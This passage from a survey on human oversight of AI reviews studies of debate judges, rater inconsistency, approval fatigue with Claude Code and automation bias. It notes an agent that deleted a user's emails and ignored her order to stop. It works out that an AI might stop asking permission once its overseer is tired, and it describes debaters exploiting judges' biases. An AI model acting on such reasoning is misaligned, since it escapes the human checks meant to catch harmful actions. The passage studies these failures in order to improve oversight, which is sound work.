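Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a trick and 49.7% when the opponent did. The 8.6-point effect is half of this difference.

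But in the debates without tricks, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Taken at face value, this means the tricks helped only the second speaker, and by a lot. The result may be due to chance, since only 72 people judged these debates, but it is a reason not to treat 8.6 points as a fixed bonus for either side.

The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. About 75 people saw each trick, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. Liu and colleagues had also tested the debates on six AI judges and kept only those where the trick won over at least one judge and drove none away. The result therefore applies to tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, and a randomly chosen piece of jargon might have less effect. This selection is fairly realistic for AI safety, since training would also keep whatever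 worked.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the trick, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side that used it. A debater who could say "my opponent is pretending there are only two suspects" might have reduced its effect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other participants chose it 63% of the time.

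The judges were also right only about 52% of the time overall, and no more often in the debates without tricks. The debaters had read the stories and the judges hadn't, so an information gap isn't enough to make debate work. A quotation could often settle the question in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but in a detective story both sides can explain the same clues, and the judge has to decide which explanation is better. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons.

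Judges did much better when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only one order for each story. They compared two stories with two others, and the suspects accused first may simply have looked guiltier.

Confidence was no guide to accuracy either. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, unlike those in the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, so giving confident judges more votes would not have helped here.

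### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

In a debate, the judge usually doesn't know which answer the AI would give by itself, but in practice she often will, because she is checking an answer the AI has already given. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*, starting from a well-known 2022 result. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

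Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations tended to end in wrong answers. People did best when they didn't consult the model. This suggests a simpler strategy in which people answer the questions they know and copy the model's answers to the rest.

Suppose a woman knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the others, so she gets 70% right. A model also gets 70% right, with its mistakes spread evenly. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the other 60%, she gets

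$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 82\%.$$

She beats both without evaluating any of the model's arguments. But once the model's knowledge includes all of hers, this strategy does no better than accepting all of the model's answers.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear on questions about long stories, where people had little knowledge of their own.

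Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time alone. The people it assisted were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who also read a one-turn debate, with an AI-written argument for each answer, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

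In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have made them right 75% of the time.

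People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Many took the lack of contrary evidence as support for the answer. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The research was of some use, because confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But experts thought only 39% of the AI-written research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

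This matters for the comparisons with consultancy, because an adviser that defends the wrong answer half the time is easy to improve on. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges, using any oversight method, had beaten a leading model that was free to choose which answer to defend. Their own experiments tested only simple methods, so they don't show whether longer debates could do it.

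Confirmation bias also complicates modelling the human as an oracle whose answers depend only on the question. A person may answer differently once she knows what the AI thinks, so a theorist would need to specify what she sees before answering as well as what she is asked.

### Average gains and predictable errors

Debate can improve people's judgments on average even if tricks easily sway them. Suppose the honest side wins 60% of debates when neither side uses tricks, and using a trick raises a side's chance of winning by nine percentage points. The honest side then wins 69% of the time if only it uses a trick, 51% if only the liar does, and 60% if both do. The judge does better than chance in all three cases, although she is biased whenever someone uses a trick. If both sides learn to exploit the bias equally well, it may do little harm.

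Some tricks may help only a dishonest debater. Such a debater might find a claim that most people wrongly believe, and an honest debater may have no equally persuasive reply. In Carro and colleagues' study, most participants with false general beliefs stayed wrong even after an honest debater had argued for the correct answer, which shows that such claims exist.

A proof about debate depends far more on judges' predictable errors than on their average gain in accuracy. We can't tell from an average accuracy of 88% whether the other 12% of verdicts are random or systematic errors. To find out, researchers would have to show each debate to many people and check whether they get the same questions wrong.

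They would also need debaters who search for those questions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended fixed, assigned statements, so the results concern average cases rather than the worst claims a debater could reach. Khan and colleagues' debaters chose among 16 versions of each argument, but training could try thousands. Applying the version of debate theory that allows for errors on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions requires knowing the error rate after a search on that scale, which none of these experiments measured.

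In another respect, the participants' task was harder than the one in the theorems, because they had to judge a whole debate, whereas the judge in the original theory only has to settle the last small point in dispute. Someone who can't work out who stole a necklace may still be able to check whether a witness said she saw the thief. People's accuracy on such small questions could be much higher than 88%, but the theorem that assumes a perfect judge requires them to be right about every such question that a dishonest debater can steer the debate to.

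## How do people behave when they rate, approve and stop AI systems?

Few people outside research have judged a debate between AI systems, but many rate chatbots' answers, approve coding agents' actions or interrupt the agents. Researchers who study these overseers have found little sign of hostility. Raters contradict themselves and share some biases, and people who must approve many actions in a row often stop reading them.

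### How steady are people's ratings?

A rater who makes only random errors should sometimes contradict herself, most often when two answers are almost equally good. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with ten participants, who chose between pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 59% when they had originally called one answer only slightly better, and 74% in the other comparisons.

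If a rater picks the better answer with probability $p$, independently each time, she agrees with herself with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 68% then corresponds to $p = 0.8$, while 59% and 74% correspond to 0.71 and 0.85. The difference between the last two fits the Boltzmann model, in which people err more when less is at stake, but 75 comparisons are too few to establish it.

Agreement between raters varies with the task. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared 300 pairs of answers agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, above the 60–75% the paper cites for comparison. In *PairPref* (2026), two people agreed 99% of the time on whether a user's known preference was relevant to a request, but only 62% of the time on exactly which replies were acceptable.

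Raters can also agree because they share a bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common problems with human ratings: longer answers look more helpful, people prefer fluent wrong answers, and raters' standards drift over time. Chatbots trained on human ratings also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which suggests that raters reward flattery.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same content more than once, on a scale of up to 100. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems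 and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues call the first kind of answer a *non-attitude*, because the person has no real opinion about the greeting. They call the second a *constructed preference*, which the person forms on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Non-attitudes are mostly harmless to an algorithm that assumes random error, since they amount to a Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 0$. Constructed preferences are more of a problem if all the raters see the same wording, because it may bias their answers in the same direction.

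In the dataset on harm, the less consistent half of raters gave scores that were on average 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. The link between consistency and higher scores may be partly an artifact, because anyone who scores almost everything near 100 will look both strict and consistent. They haven't tested whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Raters' backgrounds and personalities explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen these raters out in advance.

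### What do people compare?

To use the Boltzmann formula, a developer must decide which quantity people compare. When raters compare short clips of behaviour, the usual choice is the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this choice with a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. The van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for most moves and for hitting a sheep. Fifty people learned the game by playing it, then gave 1,812 preferences between clips.

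Suppose two clips each show a van making two moves, each with a reward of −1. In one clip the van drives towards its destination, and in the other it drives directly away. The sums are equal, so the usual model predicts that people will split evenly. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which is how far the moves fall short of the best possible ones. Driving towards the destination has a regret of 0, while driving away has a regret of 4 because the van has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. With $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

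Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did, and that an algorithm that assumed people choose by regret learned better policies from those choices. The usual model, which assumes people choose by the sum of rewards, performed so badly at first that the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons to help it. Without that batch, an algorithm using the usual model learned a policy worse than moving at random.

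One reason is that adding 2 to the reward for every move changes the total rewards of equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing those totals gives the same result whether the reward per move is −1 or +1. But with +1 per move, the van would do best to drive around forever. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result was for comparisons of complete attempts instead of clips.

Knox and colleagues kept the Boltzmann formula, so their experiment tests what people compare but not whether their errors follow the formula. The formula implies that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is available. Psychologists have known for decades that this is often false. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions *context effects*, where an irrelevant third option changes people's preference between the other two. Asking raters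 to compare only two answers at a time avoids this problem.

Developers can also try to make people fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed raters the regret or total reward of each clip, trained them to judge by one or the other, or changed only the wording of the question. Showing the numbers and training people both worked well. But showing the numbers requires already knowing the reward function, and trained raters stopped following one of the models when they moved to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Changing the question helped only in some cases. The mismatch between a proof's overseer and real raters can therefore depend partly on how developers ask for preferences.

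### Careless and automated raters

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Some raters also get an AI to do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, said they used them for open-ended questions. Fewer may do so when the task only requires a click, but *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) explains that cheating is then harder to detect, because a click has no writing style to analyse. Using a chatbot can also do more harm than clicking at random, because raters who consult the same one will share its mistakes.

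None of these figures measures how many raters lie on purpose, so designers have little basis for choosing the limit on false labels in a theorem about dishonest feedback. A share of 16% is well above the 4% or so at which Ni and Lai's bound became useless in the earlier example, but unlike their adversary, a bored rater doesn't choose the most damaging labels.

### Asking for permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they are paying attention.

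A better test is whether people notice a command that is clearly dangerous. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with such a command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, since they weren't working on their own projects.

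Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found more careful behaviour among 113 people without a software background who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action still approved 40% of these seven, but they were selective. Of these people, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because people can welcome help they didn't request, such as the call to the airport.

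Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and saw only 18 requests, spending about eight seconds on each. The plain language and the small number of requests may both have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action one by one. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

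### Decisions that nobody makes

An overseer who reads a request and misjudges it has made a wrong decision. If she clicks "approve" without reading, she hasn't made a decision about the action at all. Suppose she reads each request with probability $a$, approves everything she doesn't read, and wrongly approves a fraction $e$ of the dangerous requests she does read. She then catches a dangerous action with probability

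$$P(\text{catch}) = a\,(1 - e).$$

In the Boltzmann model, $e$ shrinks towards zero as the stakes rise, but $a$ doesn't, because an overseer who hasn't read a request doesn't know what is at stake. If she reads a fifth of the requests, she will miss four fifths of the disasters, however good her judgement is.

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is probably a fall in $a$, since people don't forget mid-session which commands are dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*.

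It could also change what an AI should do in the off-switch game. In the earlier example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, and acting without asking is worth 4. Suppose the overseer blocks 3% of good actions, the same as the share of all requests that Claude Code users reject. If she catches 17% of bad ones, waiting for her is worth

$$7 \times 0.97 - 3 \times 0.83 = 4.3,$$

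so the robot defers. If she catches only 5%, waiting is worth 3.94, and the robot acts without her. An AI that reasoned this way would ask permission early in the day and stop asking once its overseer was tired.

*The Oversight Game* models skipping a check as a deliberate choice that takes the risk into account. Some users do make that choice. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' use of files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request left out information the user needed. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading such a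 request more carefully wouldn't help much.

Inattention can also mislead an AI that learns people's preferences from their approvals. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. A system that used such approvals to decide which future actions to allow would be wrongly treating them as evidence of trust.

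### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users seem to keep supervising, but in a different way. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But Blockchain News reported from the same study that experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step beforehand. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different to begin with.

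An overseer may interrupt an agent too late or not at all. Safe interruptibility protects what the agent learns in both cases, but it doesn't undo the damage. An interruption also works only if the agent obeys it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

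*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms. People overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they follow its incorrect advice. In a randomised experiment that the report cites, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

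Effort matters because automation bias is partly a problem of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed both complacency and the uncritical acceptance of advice to how people divide their attention between tasks.

People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the rates of automation bias were only 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates cover only cases where people followed bad advice, not cases where they missed something the AI had failed to mention.

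AI help can leave people's average accuracy almost unchanged while making them worse on the questions the AI gets wrong, which matter most for oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans, usually with three people per question. Without help, the most common human answer was right on 62.5% of questions, compared with 65.3% for the AI model Claude Sonnet. When Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

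Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all questions. People could therefore correct it on about 13% of questions without its help, but on only about 7% with it. Those with help made up for this by being right more often when Sonnet was also right, which is of little use for finding the AI's mistakes. The researchers had shuffled Sonnet's suggestions and hidden its confidence to discourage people from just accepting its top suggestion. They did not randomise the groups, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

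Modelling overseers as making random errors at a fixed rate is a problem if people who see the AI's answer tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. Their errors are then concentrated in the cases where the AI is wrong and someone needs to catch the mistake. The confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found has a similar effect.

Most of these experiments use paid strangers doing short tasks with known answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this affects the results. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. The four that didn't had all tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Professionals may therefore be more careful than the experiments suggest. But short tasks with known answers can't show how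 people behave after months of approving the same agent's requests, or how well they do on work that nobody knows how to check.

### Do people teach?

The cooperative model predicts that people will change their behaviour to teach an AI, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested something close to this with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer costs the second player money.

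WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers than those who didn't. WashU reports that this happened both when participants had been told they would play against the AI later, and so might have hoped for better offers, and when they had nothing to gain. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* describes two experiments with the same pattern.

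So people do teach, and an algorithm that assumes they act as if unobserved will wrongly infer that they care more about fairness, relative to money, than their ordinary choices imply. Some of the people in the data that Milli and Dragan used may not have taught even when asked to, but the ultimatum game shows that people may teach unprompted.

This result doesn't show that the participants are cooperative in the sense of an assistance game. Someone who exaggerates her dislike of unfair offers to make an AI fairer could equally be a teacher who wants the AI to learn a value they share or a strategic overseer, like the diner with the one-star review. She behaves the same way in both cases. The difference is whether the people the AI will serve want what she is teaching it. The lesson in this game is also simple, so the game can't test whether people are good at choosing informative demonstrations,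 as the office-supplies game requires.

### Five bottlenecks

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision. A model with an arbitrary overseer allows for all five, but each more specific model leaves some out.

| Bottleneck | Leaves it out | Makes some room for it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | Boltzmann-rational raters | Limits on false labels; debate with errors on a small fraction of questions |
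| Plural and contested values | Assistance games with one human | Strategic raters |
| Limited attention and throughput | The off-switch game; debate with a perfect judge | *The Oversight Game*, if people skip checks deliberately |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | The basic off-switch game | Off-switch games where the human lacks information |
| Expertise-limited verification | Raters who judge whole answers | Debate, if the final questions are easy enough |

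When raters have different values, there may be no single correct answer that averaging their ratings could recover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons produces one score for each answer, which depends partly on which people compared which answers and on how the algorithm combines the comparisons, so the result is not a neutral "human preference". A theorem that treats disagreement as noise would count a minority's sincere preference as a mistake.

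Counterfactual reasoning is needed both by the overseer in the off-switch game, who has to know what an action would be worth before it happens, and by a rater who judges by regret, who has to know what the best move would have been. Knox and colleagues designed their delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best ones were hard to work out. Regret still predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards, so a rater's judgement of the alternatives can be useful without being perfect. The researchers expect this result to hold less well where raters have less expertise.

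Debate is designed for the last bottleneck, but some of the small questions it leaves for people may still be hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of judging how relevant a particular experiment is to deciding whether a new AI agent is scheming. A wrong answer could invalidate any safety argument that relies on that experiment. Splitting up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of alignment research.
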